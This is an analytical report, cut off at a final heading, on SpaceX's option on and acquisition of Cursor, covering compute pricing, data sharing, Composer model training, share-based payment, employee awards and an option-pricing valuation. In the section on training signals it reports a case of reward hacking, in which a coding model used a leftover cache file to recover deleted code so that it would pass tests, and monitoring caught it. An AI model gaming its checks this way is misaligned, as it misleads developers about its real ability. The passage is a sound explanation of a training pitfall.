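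Splitting the payment could have changed where the money appeared in each company's accounts. SpaceX might have reported most of it, $8.5 billion, as a cost of developing AI instead of the cost of a failed acquisition, and Cursor might have counted that part as revenue. Neither company would have gained much, because SpaceX would probably have recorded a large expense either way, and Cursor's investors would have seen that a one-time payment from a single customer was no guide to future sales.

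Of the three, tax seems the most likely to have influenced the proportions, because SpaceX had a better chance of deducting money it paid as a services fee. But SpaceX was losing money, so a deduction might have been worth little until the company had enough profit to use it.

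## The computing contract and the joint work on models

Under the compute agreement, Cursor got time on SpaceX's GPU clusters to train its own models and, in exchange, helped improve existing models, including SpaceX's Grok. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that the two companies would also "potentially" develop new models and products together.

SpaceX also told investors that programmers' daily use of Cursor produces "valuable developer interaction data", and that access to this data would improve the training of SpaceX's own models.

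### A rough price for the capacity

SpaceX's prospectus summary did not give the number of GPUs that Cursor would get or a price for them. The best public figure is still "tens of thousands", from a Business Insider report that SiliconANGLE cited.

SpaceX's contracts with other customers allow a rough estimate of what the computing was worth. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or about $3,850 a month per GPU. SpaceX seems to have added the number of GPUs only in its June filing, since the passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted from the May version gives the monthly fee but not the number of GPUs.

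Google agreed to a much higher price per chip. From October it was to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, according to *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). SpaceX used a lower rate to estimate the size of the computing market, $3.33 per GPU per hour, which was the median price that specialist cloud companies charged in 2025.

The table applies each rate to two possible allocations. These are illustrations, since Cursor's actual allocation and rate may have been quite different.

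| Basis for the price | Per GPU per month | 20,000 GPUs per month | 50,000 GPUs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rental rate in 2025 | $2,430 | $49 million | $122 million |
| Anthropic's contract | $3,850 | $77 million | $192 million |
| Google's contract | $8,360 | $167 million | $418 million |

The rates differ so much partly because newer GPUs do more work than older ones. The contracts can also differ in length, storage and networking. Anthropic's contract is fairly flexible, because either company can end it on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

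The closest deal in size may be the one with Reflection, a startup that builds open AI models. Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month for capacity at Colossus II, including Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That would rent about 39,000 GPUs at Anthropic's rate or 18,000 at Google's.

Cursor would have struggled to pay such prices by itself. At Anthropic's rate, 50,000 GPUs would cost $2.3 billion a year, more than the $2 billion funding round that Cursor gave up. The monthly bill of $192 million would also exceed Cursor's February revenue of about $167 million. If SpaceX supplied the chips free or at a large discount, they could have been worth as much to Cursor as the funding round. If it charged the full price, Cursor mainly gained quick access to a large cluster.

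Cursor could have had far less than all of Colossus, despite the "million H100" figure in SpaceX's announcement. Anthropic's contract covered 325,000 GPUs, nearly half of the roughly 700,000 that Asplund counted, and SpaceX was also training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. SpaceX was renting Cursor's rival Anthropic several times as many chips as it reportedly planned to give Cursor.

### What SpaceX could do with Cursor's data

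SpaceX mentioned three kinds of data in its prospectus: the prompts developers write, the rounds of revision that follow, and developers' decisions about how to structure software. It did not say in the summary whether it would receive the raw records, a filtered version, or only models that Cursor had trained on them. The difference matters to customers because a raw record of a coding session can contain a company's unpublished source code.

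Cursor had also promised customers who used its privacy mode that it would not train on their code, and a company could turn the mode on for its whole team. Unless Cursor changed those terms, it could not properly give that code to SpaceX for training either. Cursor therefore had less usable data than its million daily users would suggest, and more of it probably came from individual developers than from large companies.

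In May, Cursor wrote that a model it was training with SpaceX's AI division would use "our combined data and training techniques", the clearest public sign that the companies pooled data. Cursor did not specify which data.

It is also unclear who owns the jointly made models. SpaceX states in its prospectus summary that Anthropic keeps the rights to its own content, models and related data, but makes no similar statement about Cursor. The difference is understandable, because Anthropic was only renting computers, while Cursor's and SpaceX's engineers were working on the same models. The unpublished compute agreement presumably covers ownership of those models. This determined what Cursor could take with it if the purchase fell through, but it mattered much less from August, when SpaceX came to own both companies' models.

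### How a coding session becomes a training signal

SpaceX described data from AI-assisted coding as "context-rich" and "verifiable". A coding session often contains both a request and evidence of whether the answer worked, because someone can run the program. Most text on the internet gives a model no evidence of whether the text is correct.

Cursor's research team gives a good example in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). One of Cursor's own programs would try a task up to three times. The second and third attempts succeeded, but the program still reported that all three had failed. A developer described the problem in a couple of lines, pointed the AI agent to a section of code and the server logs, and asked for a fix. To succeed, the agent has to do roughly the following:

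1. Read the code, which is correct as the developer wrote it.
2. Search the logs, while ignoring several unrelated warnings.
3. Work out that a build tool, which converts the code into a form the computer can run, has mistranslated one line, so that the error from a failed attempt stays in memory and reappears at the end.
4. Change the code to avoid the fault and run the program again.

The result of the last step shows whether the agent's diagnosis was right. Cursor used this problem to test its models, but it trains them on similar problems through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task repeatedly, and training favors the behavior that earned higher scores.

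Suppose a model makes eight attempts from identical copies of the project, and three of them work. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.375. Training makes the choices in each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and those in each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of −0.375. If all eight attempts succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Cursor therefore needs a steady supply of problems that its model solves only some of the time. (Its actual scoring also rewards concise, well-styled code and penalizes wasted effort.)

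Real sessions are a good source of such problems. In Cursor's own test set, built from its engineers' sessions, the median request is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. In the public tests that Cursor examined, the requests are at least three times as long, but the solutions change only 7 to 10 lines. A model trained only on problems like those in the public tests gets little practice in interpreting vague requests.

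Cursor can also learn from users directly. On its *Composer* product page, it describes giving new versions of the model to users, treating their interactions as a reward signal, and releasing an improved version several times a day. For example, whether a developer keeps or undoes an edit gives some evidence of whether it was good. This evidence is weaker than a test result, since people accept code with hidden bugs and reject working code because they dislike its style. But it is available for the many requests that have no test, and a company without a popular coding product cannot easily get it.

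Passing a test is not conclusive either. Cursor makes some training problems by removing a feature from a working project, asking the model to rebuild it, and checking the result with the project's existing tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a case in which the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools; otherwise, training would have rewarded the model for searching for leftover files.

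### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Before it had SpaceX's chips, Cursor had shown that it could train a good coding model. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, which it built from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

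How much this improved Kimi depends on the test. On CursorBench, the company's own test set, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Cursor measured Kimi at 65.1% on that test, but Moonshot had reported 73.0%, which would mean almost no improvement. The Terminal-Bench result suggests that much of the gain was real, even if Cursor tuned its model to its own test.

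Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, a month after it signed the option agreement. The model started from the same version of Kimi but used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes during training. A session can run to hundreds of steps, so one bad step, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, barely affects the final score. Cursor inserted a short hint at that step, observed how the hint changed the model's choices, and trained the model to make the better choices without it.

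Accounts differ on whether Composer 2.5 used SpaceX's chips. Business Insider reported in April that Cursor would train the model on them. Musk later posted that part of the training had run on Colossus II, according to BestHub's *Composer 2.5 Delivers Opus‑level Performance at One‑Tenth the Cost*. But Digital Applied (2026) concluded from Cursor's announcement that Colossus was meant for the next model. Cursor mentioned Colossus II only in connection with that larger model, though this doesn't rule out some earlier use. Most likely, Cursor used SpaceX's chips for part of Composer 2.5's training but relied mostly on methods it already had.

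Cursor published these results, comparing Composer 2.5 with the leading models of May 2026:

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 69.3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 77.8% | 82.7% |

Composer 2's CursorBench score is lower here than in March because version 3.1 has harder tasks. The CursorBench scores for Claude and GPT are from their highest effort settings. At their default settings, both scored below Composer 2.5.

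Composer 2.5 roughly matched Claude on all three tests, but was 13 points behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. Its clearer advantage was cost. In one comparison, it averaged $0.44 per task in fast mode, while Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort in Claude Code cost $4.14, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor had been paying Anthropic and OpenAI for their models, so the lower cost may have mattered more to it than the difference in test scores.

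### The jointly trained models

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computing. The companies were training the new model from scratch, so it would not depend on Kimi.

In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed in August.

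It is unclear whether either of these was the larger model that Cursor had announced. In December, after the app had become Grok Build, Cursor's product page still listed Composer 2.5 as the latest Composer and described the larger model as in training. Cursor may not have updated the page, or the joint work may have gone into Grok instead of a new Composer. Cursor had released Composer 2.5 only two months after Composer 2, so a gap of more than six months after that suggests its priorities had changed.

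SpaceX exercised the option about three weeks before Grok 4.5 came out. PitchBook had expected it to buy Cursor only if Cursor first used Colossus to train a coding model that could compete with the best. If SpaceX applied such a test, the public could not yet see the result when it decided. SpaceX could have seen private results from the unfinished model, and it could also judge Cursor's team by Composer 2.5.

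### If SpaceX had walked away

If SpaceX had ended the option in early June, Cursor would have kept its editor, customers, training software and Composer 2.5. SpaceX could not have taken away the Kimi model that Composer was built on, because Moonshot had already released it for anyone to download.

Cursor could also have gone back to other computing suppliers. ABI Research names CoreWeave, Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten among the companies Cursor used. Cursor had trained Composer 2 with GPUs in three regions, while Fireworks ran copies of the model in the United States and Europe to generate practice attempts. After each training step, Cursor sent these sites only the changes to the model, a few gigabytes of data, so it did not need everything in one giant data center.

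Without the purchase, Cursor would probably have lost access to Colossus, although SpaceX's prospectus summary doesn't specify whether the compute agreement would have ended with the option. The $10 billion in fees would have covered much of the cost of replacing it. Before tax, that sum would rent 50,000 GPUs for more than four years at Anthropic's rate, or for two years at Google's. Lost time would have been harder to make up. Cursor would have had to find that many chips while other AI companies also wanted them, and it might have had to restart the larger model if it had no right to take the unfinished version.

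Cursor also could not have fully taken back its data, because deleting records does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Unless the contract required otherwise, SpaceX could have kept any improvement in Grok and used it to compete with Cursor. But SpaceX would have stopped receiving new sessions, so it could not have kept learning from what developers did with each new version of the model.

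## How $60 billion became SpaceX shares

SpaceX paid for Cursor in new Class A shares. The companies fixed the price in dollars and left the number of shares open until the closing:

number of SpaceX shares = $60 billion ÷ average closing price

The average closing price covered the seven trading days before the purchase closed and was weighted by trading volume. If SpaceX had closed at $130 on a day when 100 million shares changed hands and at $140 on a day when 50 million did, the weighted average would be $133.33 instead of the simple average of $135. Averaging over several days also limits the effect of one unusual day.

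The number of shares depends heavily on the price:

| Average closing price | SpaceX shares for $60 billion |
|---|---|
| $135 (the offer price in June) | 444 million |
| $192.46 (the close on 15 June) | 312 million |
| $211 (a further rise) | 284 million |

*SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026) used the middle price on the day the companies signed the merger agreement.

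### Who bore changes in the share price

A buyer paying in shares can instead fix the number of shares at signing and let their value change. If SpaceX had promised 312 million shares in June, Cursor's shareholders would have carried the risk of price changes for the two months before closing. A fall in the share price to $135 would have cut the payment to about $42 billion, and a rise to $211 would have increased it to about $66 billion.

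Under the actual terms, SpaceX's existing shareholders bore the risk of a fall in the share price until the number of shares was settled. The lower the price, the more shares SpaceX had to issue, and the smaller the part of the company its existing shareholders kept. Once the number was settled, Cursor's shareholders gained or lost with the share price like any other SpaceX shareholder. Lazarus noted that a fall before the closing would give Cursor's side more shares and so more upside, but this would help them only if the price later recovered.

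Some deals of this kind include a collar, which limits how far the number of shares can move. For example, a contract might promise $60 billion in shares but never more than 450 million of them. Once that limit is reached, the seller bears any further fall in the share price. SpaceX and Cursor included no collar or minimum share price in the merger agreement, and neither could cancel just because the price had moved.

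SpaceX's shareholders were therefore exposed to a very large fall in its share price. Morningstar's *SpaceX* gives the stock a fair value of $62 a share, and at that price SpaceX would have had to issue about 968 million shares. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones for an acquisition. But SpaceX had about 13 billion shares, so its share price would have had to fall to about $23 before that rule applied.

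### The shares issued at the closing

SpaceX issued 389,289,254 Class A shares on 14 August, according to Autobound (2026), a sales-data service. The shares went to holders of Cursor's common and preferred stock. Dividing $60 billion by that number gives a misleading price of about $154 a share, because the $60 billion also covered employees' stock options and stock units. Most of those became SpaceX options and units at the closing, not shares.

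The merger agreement sets out the calculation in two steps:

1. Divide $60 billion by Cursor's "fully diluted" share count, which includes all outstanding options and stock units as well as common and preferred stock. This gives a value for each Cursor share.
2. Divide that value by the average closing price. This gives the number of SpaceX shares for each Cursor share.

Cursor listed its shares and awards as of 18 April in the same agreement. Applying the formula to those counts gives approximately the following:

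| Type of holding | Cursor shares | Part of the $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Common stock | 20.8 million | $26.5 billion |
| Preferred stock | 19.4 million | $24.7 billion |
| Options | 5.1 million | $6.4 billion |
| Stock units | 1.8 million | $2.3 billion |
| Total | 47.1 million | $60 billion |

Each Cursor share was therefore worth about $1,275, and common and preferred stock together accounted for about $51.3 billion. Dividing that by the 389.3 million SpaceX shares issued gives an average closing price of about $132, so each Cursor share became about 9.7 SpaceX shares.

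The market price supports this estimate. SpaceX shares were up about 3.6% at $136.20 when The Next Web reported the closing, so they had ended the previous trading day at about $131.50.

The estimate could be off by several dollars because it uses April share counts. If employees had turned a million options into stock before August, the average would be about $135. If the number of shares issued leaves out restricted stock that employees had not yet fully earned, the average would be about $123. Neither adjustment brings it close to $154.

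At $132, the full $60 billion came to about 455 million SpaceX shares, including those promised under options and stock units. That is about 144 million more than at the June price of $192.46. The extra shares were worth about $19 billion at closing, which is roughly what Cursor's shareholders would have lost if the companies had fixed the number of shares in June.

Part of the fall came shortly before the seven-day period began. SpaceX's shares dropped as much as 11% after the company reported its first results as a listed company, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. At an 11% lower price, SpaceX would need about 12% more shares to pay $60 billion.

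The treatment of options slightly favored SpaceX. The formula counts each option as a full share, although its holder must pay an exercise price to get the stock. It does not add those future payments to the $60 billion. If the average exercise price were $100, for example, employees would pay about $506 million. Adding that sum would have raised the value of each Cursor share by about $11, or less than 1%.

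### How much the purchase diluted SpaceX's shareholders

Dilution is the drop in existing shareholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. SpaceX had about 13 billion shares before the purchase, judging from the $2.51 trillion market value that Lazarus gives at $192.46 a share. The 389 million new shares equaled about 3.0% of that. If every converted option and unit also became a share, the new shares would equal about 3.5%. In that case, an investor who owned 1% of SpaceX before the closing would own about 0.966% afterward, assuming SpaceX issued no other shares.

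Estimates of the dilution in June ranged from about 2.4% to 3.5%, mainly because they used different valuations of SpaceX. Miller (2026), in *SpaceX Acquires AI Code Editor Cursor for $60 Billion*, put it at about 3.4%, using SpaceX's "post-IPO valuation". That matches $60 billion divided by the roughly $1.75 trillion valuation at which SpaceX sold its shares. Dividing instead by its market value a few days later, $2.51 trillion, gives 2.4%. Small differences in the assumed valuation or share count could raise the 3.4% figure to 3.5%.

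None of these estimates could be final in June, because the number of shares depended on the price in August. The result was near the top of the range because SpaceX's shares had fallen back to about their offer price.

SpaceX's shareholders paid for Cursor with part of their company, so they lost money on the exchange only if Cursor was worth less than the shares they gave up. Lazarus wrote that, in theory, the deal cost Musk "almost nothing", since SpaceX's market value had risen by about $740 billion since the offering, but shareholders would have had that gain without buying Cursor.

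The purchase had little effect on who controls SpaceX. Musk holds nearly all the votes through a separate class of stock, according to a PitchBook analyst whom Lazarus quotes, so the dilution mainly affected shareholders' claim on future profits.

### What happened to employees' awards

Technology companies usually pay staff partly in stock that vests, meaning that employees earn it over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave. Cursor's employees held three main kinds of award:

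- **Stock units** are promises to deliver shares later. Units that had vested, but for which Cursor had not yet delivered the stock, became SpaceX shares. Unvested units became SpaceX units.
- **Restricted shares** are shares that an employee already holds but can lose by leaving too soon. Unvested ones became restricted SpaceX shares.
- **Options** let employees buy shares at a fixed exercise price. These became options on SpaceX shares, whether or not they had vested.

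The converted awards kept their existing vesting schedules, so the purchase alone did not make them vest sooner. An employee with 1,000 Cursor units due to vest in 2027 would have received about 9,680 SpaceX units due to vest on the same schedule, worth about $1.27 million at the estimated average price.

For options, SpaceX also adjusted the exercise price. An option to buy one Cursor share for $100 became an option to buy about 9.7 SpaceX shares for roughly $10.33 each. Exercising it still cost about $100 in total, and the employee's potential profit at the closing was essentially unchanged.

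Employees who held options faced a different risk from shareholders. An option loses value faster than a share when the price falls, and becomes worthless if the share price stays below the exercise price until the option expires. Employees who joined Cursor early probably had low exercise prices, so SpaceX's shares would have had to fall very far to make their options worthless. A smaller fall would have been enough for those who joined after Cursor's valuation rose.

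SpaceX also agreed to protections for holders of converted awards who lost their jobs. An unpublished schedule contains the details, as well as the rules for awards tied to performance targets. Existing rights to faster vesting after a dismissal remained in force.

For a year after the closing, SpaceX had to keep employees' combined salaries and target cash bonuses at least as high as before. The promise did not cover new stock awards, so SpaceX could decide how much additional stock to offer employees as their old awards ran out.

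### The agreements to vest again

Some Cursor employees had already earned their shares and could have left after the purchase without losing them. SpaceX therefore asked certain employees to sign "revest agreements", under which an employee puts vested shares back at risk and earns them again by staying.

Suppose a founder owns a million fully vested shares and agrees that half of them will vest again over two years. If the founder leaves after one year, the company might take back 250,000 shares, or buy them back at a low price. These numbers are hypothetical, because SpaceX did not publish the form of the agreement or disclose in its filing who signed, the number of shares, or the vesting period.

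Some of the agreements were in place before the companies signed the merger agreement on 16 June. The contract refers to "Key Stockholders" who had already signed. That group very probably included at least some of the four founders, but the option agreement that defines the term is unpublished. Cursor had to use its "reasonable best efforts" to get the rest of the employees on an unpublished list to sign before the closing.

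SpaceX had reason to want these agreements because the purchase made Cursor's founders billionaires, at least on paper, and salary alone would have given them little reason to stay. SpaceX had hired two of Cursor's senior leaders weeks before it got the option, so it knew how easily another company could recruit the rest. The agreements could not force anyone to stay, but they made leaving more expensive.

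They also mean that part of the $60 billion was payment for future work, even though the formula treats all of it as the price of the company. The size of that part can't be calculated without the number of shares involved.

### Limits on selling the shares

SpaceX issued the shares to Cursor's shareholders privately, under an exemption from the requirement to register stock with the US securities regulator. The law restricts the public resale of such shares, so the shareholders could not necessarily sell them immediately, even though SpaceX was a listed company.

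Holders usually sell such shares under the SEC's Rule 144. Investors who have no control over the company must generally wait six months from the closing, until 14 February 2027, and can then sell only if the company is up to date with its public reports. That reporting condition ends after a year. Directors, senior executives and others with control over the company face further limits, including on how much they can sell at once.

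Registering the shares for resale would let holders sell sooner. The merger agreement mentions a "Resale Registration Statement", which suggests that the companies expected SpaceX to file one, but it gives no deadline.

To exchange their Cursor stock, shareholders also had to sign a letter containing a lock-up, a contractual ban on selling for a set period. SpaceX did not publish the letter, so the length of the lock-up and any early release dates are not public. Holders could sell only when neither the lock-up nor the legal restriction still applied to them.

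Employees whose stock vested later may have been able to sell more easily. SpaceX promised to register the shares behind the converted awards as soon as practicable after the closing. Shares registered this way are generally not subject to the six-month wait, although a lock-up could still apply.

The agreement required SpaceX to cooperate reasonably if a venture capital fund wanted to give its SpaceX shares to its own investors instead of selling them and distributing the cash.

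These limits protected SpaceX's share price from a sudden increase in supply. The 389 million shares equaled about 70% of the 555.6 million that SpaceX had planned to sell in its public offering, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026).

### The value after the closing

The $60 billion value was fixed only for the closing. At $136.20, the share price when The Next Web reported the completion, the shares issued to Cursor's stockholders were worth about $53.0 billion, which was $1.7 billion more than at the estimated seven-day average price.

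The following week was worse for SpaceX's shares, which fell as a second large group of existing shareholders became free to sell, according to the report that Autobound carried. About 319 million shares came out of lock-up on Thursday 20 August. The Cursor issue was larger than that release, so its resale terms mattered to other investors too.

From the closing to December 2026, the value of the payment depended on SpaceX's share price. Every $10 change added or removed about $3.9 billion for the shares issued at the closing, or about $4.6 billion with the employee awards included. The table shows the value at several prices, counting each option as a full share, as the purchase formula did:

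| SpaceX share price | Shares issued at closing | Including employee awards |
|---|---|---|
| $192.46 | $74.9 billion | $87.7 billion |
| $136.20 | $53.0 billion | $62.0 billion |
| $100 | $38.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| $62 | $24.1 billion | $28.2 billion |

The lowest price is Morningstar's estimate of fair value, not a forecast of where the stock would trade. If the shares fell that far, Cursor's former owners would have less than half of what they received in August. In early December, the six-month wait under Rule 144 had more than two months left. Cursor's former investors could not yet have sold their shares on the open market unless SpaceX had registered them and the lock-up had ended.

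## What the choice between buying and paying was worth

SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it ended the option, so buying Cursor could make sense even if the company was worth somewhat less than the $60 billion price.

### The $50 billion threshold

Let V be what owning Cursor was worth to SpaceX, in billions of dollars. Suppose for now that SpaceX's shares were worth exactly their market price, so that paying in shares cost as much as paying cash. Buying would leave SpaceX with V − 60, and ending the option would leave it with −10. Buying is better when

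V − 60 > −10, which means V > 50.

If V was 55, for example, SpaceX would lose $5 billion by buying Cursor but $10 billion by walking away.

A company that always takes the better choice gets the larger of the two results:

max(V − 60, −10) = −10 + max(V − 50, 0)

The right-hand side describes an ordinary call option. The holder pays a premium of $10 billion and can then buy at the strike price of $50 billion. The totals match the contract, since SpaceX would spend $60 billion if it bought and $10 billion if it didn't.

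Misreading the fee changes the threshold, the value of Cursor above which buying was better than paying. Nusca's early reading was that SpaceX owed the $10 billion even if it bought Cursor. Buying would then have left SpaceX with V − 70, where V is Cursor's value to SpaceX in billions of dollars, and the threshold would have been $60 billion.

The next table shows both sides' results in billions of dollars, excluding tax on the fee and assuming that Cursor was worth as much to its owners as to SpaceX.

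| V | SpaceX's better choice | SpaceX's gain or loss | What Cursor's owners have afterward | Owners' gain or loss compared with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Pay | −10 | 40 (the company plus the fee) | +10 |
| 50 | Either | −10 | 60 | +10 |
| 60 | Buy | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 90 | Buy | +30 | 60 | −30 |

Cursor's owners gave up any value above $60 billion. In return, they would gain $10 billion if the company turned out to be worth $50 billion or less.

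The two sides' gains cancel out only because the table uses the same value for Cursor whether or not SpaceX owns it. If Cursor was worth $45 billion alone and $65 billion as part of SpaceX, a purchase would make SpaceX $5 billion better off and Cursor's owners $15 billion better off.

### Work already done, and computing still to come

Money that SpaceX had already spent did not change the threshold. Suppose it had provided $1 billion of free computing by June. Buying would then leave it with V − 61, and not buying would leave it with −11, so it should still buy when V is above 50.

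The same is true of benefits that SpaceX could keep without buying Cursor. If the joint work had already made Grok $2 billion more valuable, SpaceX would have that $2 billion either way. V should therefore include only what ownership would add. That is harder to estimate, because it is unclear from the published terms whether the joint work would have continued without a purchase. Lazarus described the alternative to buying as continuing to work with Cursor under existing contracts and paying the fees. If he is right, SpaceX could have had some of the partnership's benefits without owning Cursor, and V was lower.

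Future computing was different, because it could raise V while the price stayed at $60 billion. Suppose V was $52 billion, and another $1 billion of computing would raise it to $58 billion. SpaceX's loss from buying would shrink from $8 billion to $2 billion, a gain of $6 billion for $1 billion of computing. A startup with a better model would normally ask for a higher price, but Cursor had already agreed to $60 billion.

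If the same $1 billion raised V from 35 to 41, SpaceX would still choose not to buy, and Cursor's owners would keep the improvement. SpaceX therefore had the most reason to be generous with its chips if it already expected to buy. Cursor's owners had the opposite incentive, because once V passed 50, further improvements would not raise the price they received. The SpaceX shares they would receive gave them only a small reason to keep improving the product, since they would own only about 3% of SpaceX.

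### Paying in shares

SpaceX planned to pay for Cursor in new shares, and a share's market price can differ from what the share is really worth. Let q be the true value divided by the market price at the closing, when the average closing price would set the number of shares. If q is 0.8, shares with a market price of $60 billion are really worth $48 billion, and that is what SpaceX's existing shareholders give up. Buying now costs 60q instead of 60, so the threshold becomes

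V > 60q − 10

| q | True cost of buying | Threshold for V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $48 billion | $38 billion |
| 1.0 | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| 1.2 | $72 billion | $62 billion |

After the listing, SpaceX had to pay the fee in cash, so overpriced shares would lower the cost of buying but not the cost of walking away. If SpaceX could still have paid the fee in shares, as it could before the listing, the threshold would have been 50q, which at q = 0.8 is $40 billion instead of $38 billion. If the shares were underpriced, a cash fee would make walking away slightly more attractive than a fee paid in shares would.

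An investor who considers SpaceX overpriced may think the same of Cursor, since enthusiasm for AI raised the value of both. Suppose Cursor's apparent value, M, is too high by the same proportion, so that its true value is V = qM. SpaceX should then buy when M exceeds 60 − 10/q. At q = 0.8, this threshold is $47.5 billion, so the cash fee still makes buying more attractive, but much less so than with a threshold of $38 billion.

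Franco Granda, who wrote PitchBook's note on the deal in April, told Lazarus in June that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels". A higher stock price makes the deal cheaper only if the stock rises above its true value and stays there until closing. A rise that reflects better prospects for SpaceX leaves q at 1, and a temporary rise in June would not reduce the number of shares issued in August.

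Estimates of the true value differ enormously. Morningstar's $62 a share gives a q of about 0.32 at the 15 June closing price of $192.46, which would put the threshold at only about $9 billion. But the share price fell before the purchase closed. The next table uses the estimated average closing price of $132 and several possible true values:

| Assumed true value of a SpaceX share | q | True cost of buying | Threshold for V |
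|---|---|---|---|
| $62 (Morningstar's estimate) | 0.47 | $28 billion | $18 billion |
| $135 (the offer price) | 1.02 | $61 billion | $51 billion |
| $169 (Morningstar's best case) | 1.28 | $77 billion | $67 billion |
| $226 (the June peak) | 1.71 | $103 billion | $93 billion |

SpaceX had to choose in June, before it knew the August price, so the thresholds in this table show how good the decision looked afterward.

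OnlyCFO's newsletter post *Cursor Wins as SpaceX Investors Lose* (2026) compares SpaceX's share price with its $226 peak about 45 days earlier. The shares had fallen by roughly 52%, and the post suggests that SpaceX "probably feels like" it is paying about $125 billion. That would be the true cost only if the shares were still worth $226 while trading at around $108. If the market had corrected an inflated price, the cost was still $60 billion. The shares recovered somewhat before the closing, which lowers the $125 billion figure to $103 billion by the same reasoning.

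OnlyCFO also warns of a vicious cycle in which a falling share price forces SpaceX to issue more shares, and the dilution lowers the price further. This effect is real but was small here. SpaceX would have issued shares equal to about 2% of those it already had at $226, and about 4% at $108. The extra dilution from halving the share price therefore reduced the value of each existing share by only about 2%. Cursor would have had to be much larger relative to SpaceX for the cycle to get out of control.

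Morningstar called the purchase "more or less value-neutral" and lowered its estimate of SpaceX's value from $63 to $62 a share. On about 13 billion shares, that is a loss of $13 billion, close to the $10 billion SpaceX would have lost by walking away. Because the estimates are rounded to whole dollars, the loss could be anything up to about $26 billion, so we can't tell from them which choice was better. But in Morningstar's best case, the purchase raised SpaceX's value from $154 to $169 a share, a gain of nearly $200 billion. The case for buying therefore depended heavily on how likely the best outcomes were.

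### Pricing the option with Black–Scholes

The payoff formula shows when to buy but not whether $10 billion was a fair price for having the choice. The usual tool for that question is the Black–Scholes formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. It gives the value of a call option, C, as

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

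The formula has five inputs:

- S, the present value of the asset
- K, the strike price, here $50 billion
- T, the time left in years
- r, the interest rate
- σ, the volatility, which measures how much the asset's value typically swings in a year

N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Roughly, the first term is the value the holder expects to receive and the second is the amount the holder expects to pay, both counting only cases where the holder buys.

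Volatility makes the option more valuable because SpaceX would keep any gain in Cursor's value above $50 billion but lose no more than the $10 billion premium if that value fell. Since the premium is known, the option-pricing formula can be solved for the volatility at which $10 billion is a fair price.

Suppose that Cursor was worth $50 billion in April, the option had eight months to run, and interest was zero. With S equal to K, the formula shrinks to

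C = S × [2 × N(σ√T / 2) − 1]

The steps are then:

1. Divide the premium by the value: 10 / 50 = 0.2.
2. Solve 2N − 1 = 0.2, which gives N = 0.6.
3. Look up the point below which a bell curve has 60% of its area, which is 0.253. So σ√T = 0.507.
4. Divide by the square root of 8/12, which is 0.816. The result is σ = 0.62, or 62% a year.

At that volatility, Cursor would have about a two-thirds chance of being worth between $26 billion and $73 billion after eight months. If its prospects were more uncertain than that, SpaceX got the option cheaply.

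The implied volatility depends heavily on Cursor's value in April. If Cursor was worth only $40 billion, the same premium implies a volatility of about 102%. If it was already worth $60 billion, SpaceX could have gained $10 billion by exercising immediately at the $50 billion strike. That gain equals the premium, so the implied volatility would be zero. Any higher volatility would make the option worth more than the premium. At 62%, for example, it would be worth about $16.7 billion.

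The eight months are also an assumption, since the expiry date is unpublished. ABI Research's deadline of 30 days after the listing would have given the option a life of only 12 weeks. A shorter life leaves less time for large changes in value, so the same premium implies a much higher volatility:

| Cursor's value in April | Implied volatility, 8 months | Implied volatility, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
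| $40 billion | 102% | 173% |
| $50 billion | 62% | 106% |
| $60 billion | 0% | 0% |

Traded options give some idea of normal volatility. Hypercall's *SpaceX Paid $10 Billion for a Call Option on Cursor* (2026) lists volatilities of about 42% for Nvidia, 44.5% for bitcoin and 101% for the energy company Bloom Energy, all for options expiring in December. Options on SpaceX's own shares began trading on 16 June, just after the listing. Their prices that day implied a move of 27.2% in either direction by 17 July, according to Schwab Network's *Market Minute*. That is equivalent to an annual volatility of at least 93%, though new stocks are often unusually volatile in their first weeks.

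A volatility of 62% does not seem high for a startup whose valuation tripled between June and November 2025. If the option lasted eight months and Cursor was worth $50 billion, SpaceX probably paid a fair price or less. If it lasted only 12 weeks, $10 billion looks much closer to full price.

### Where the model fits badly

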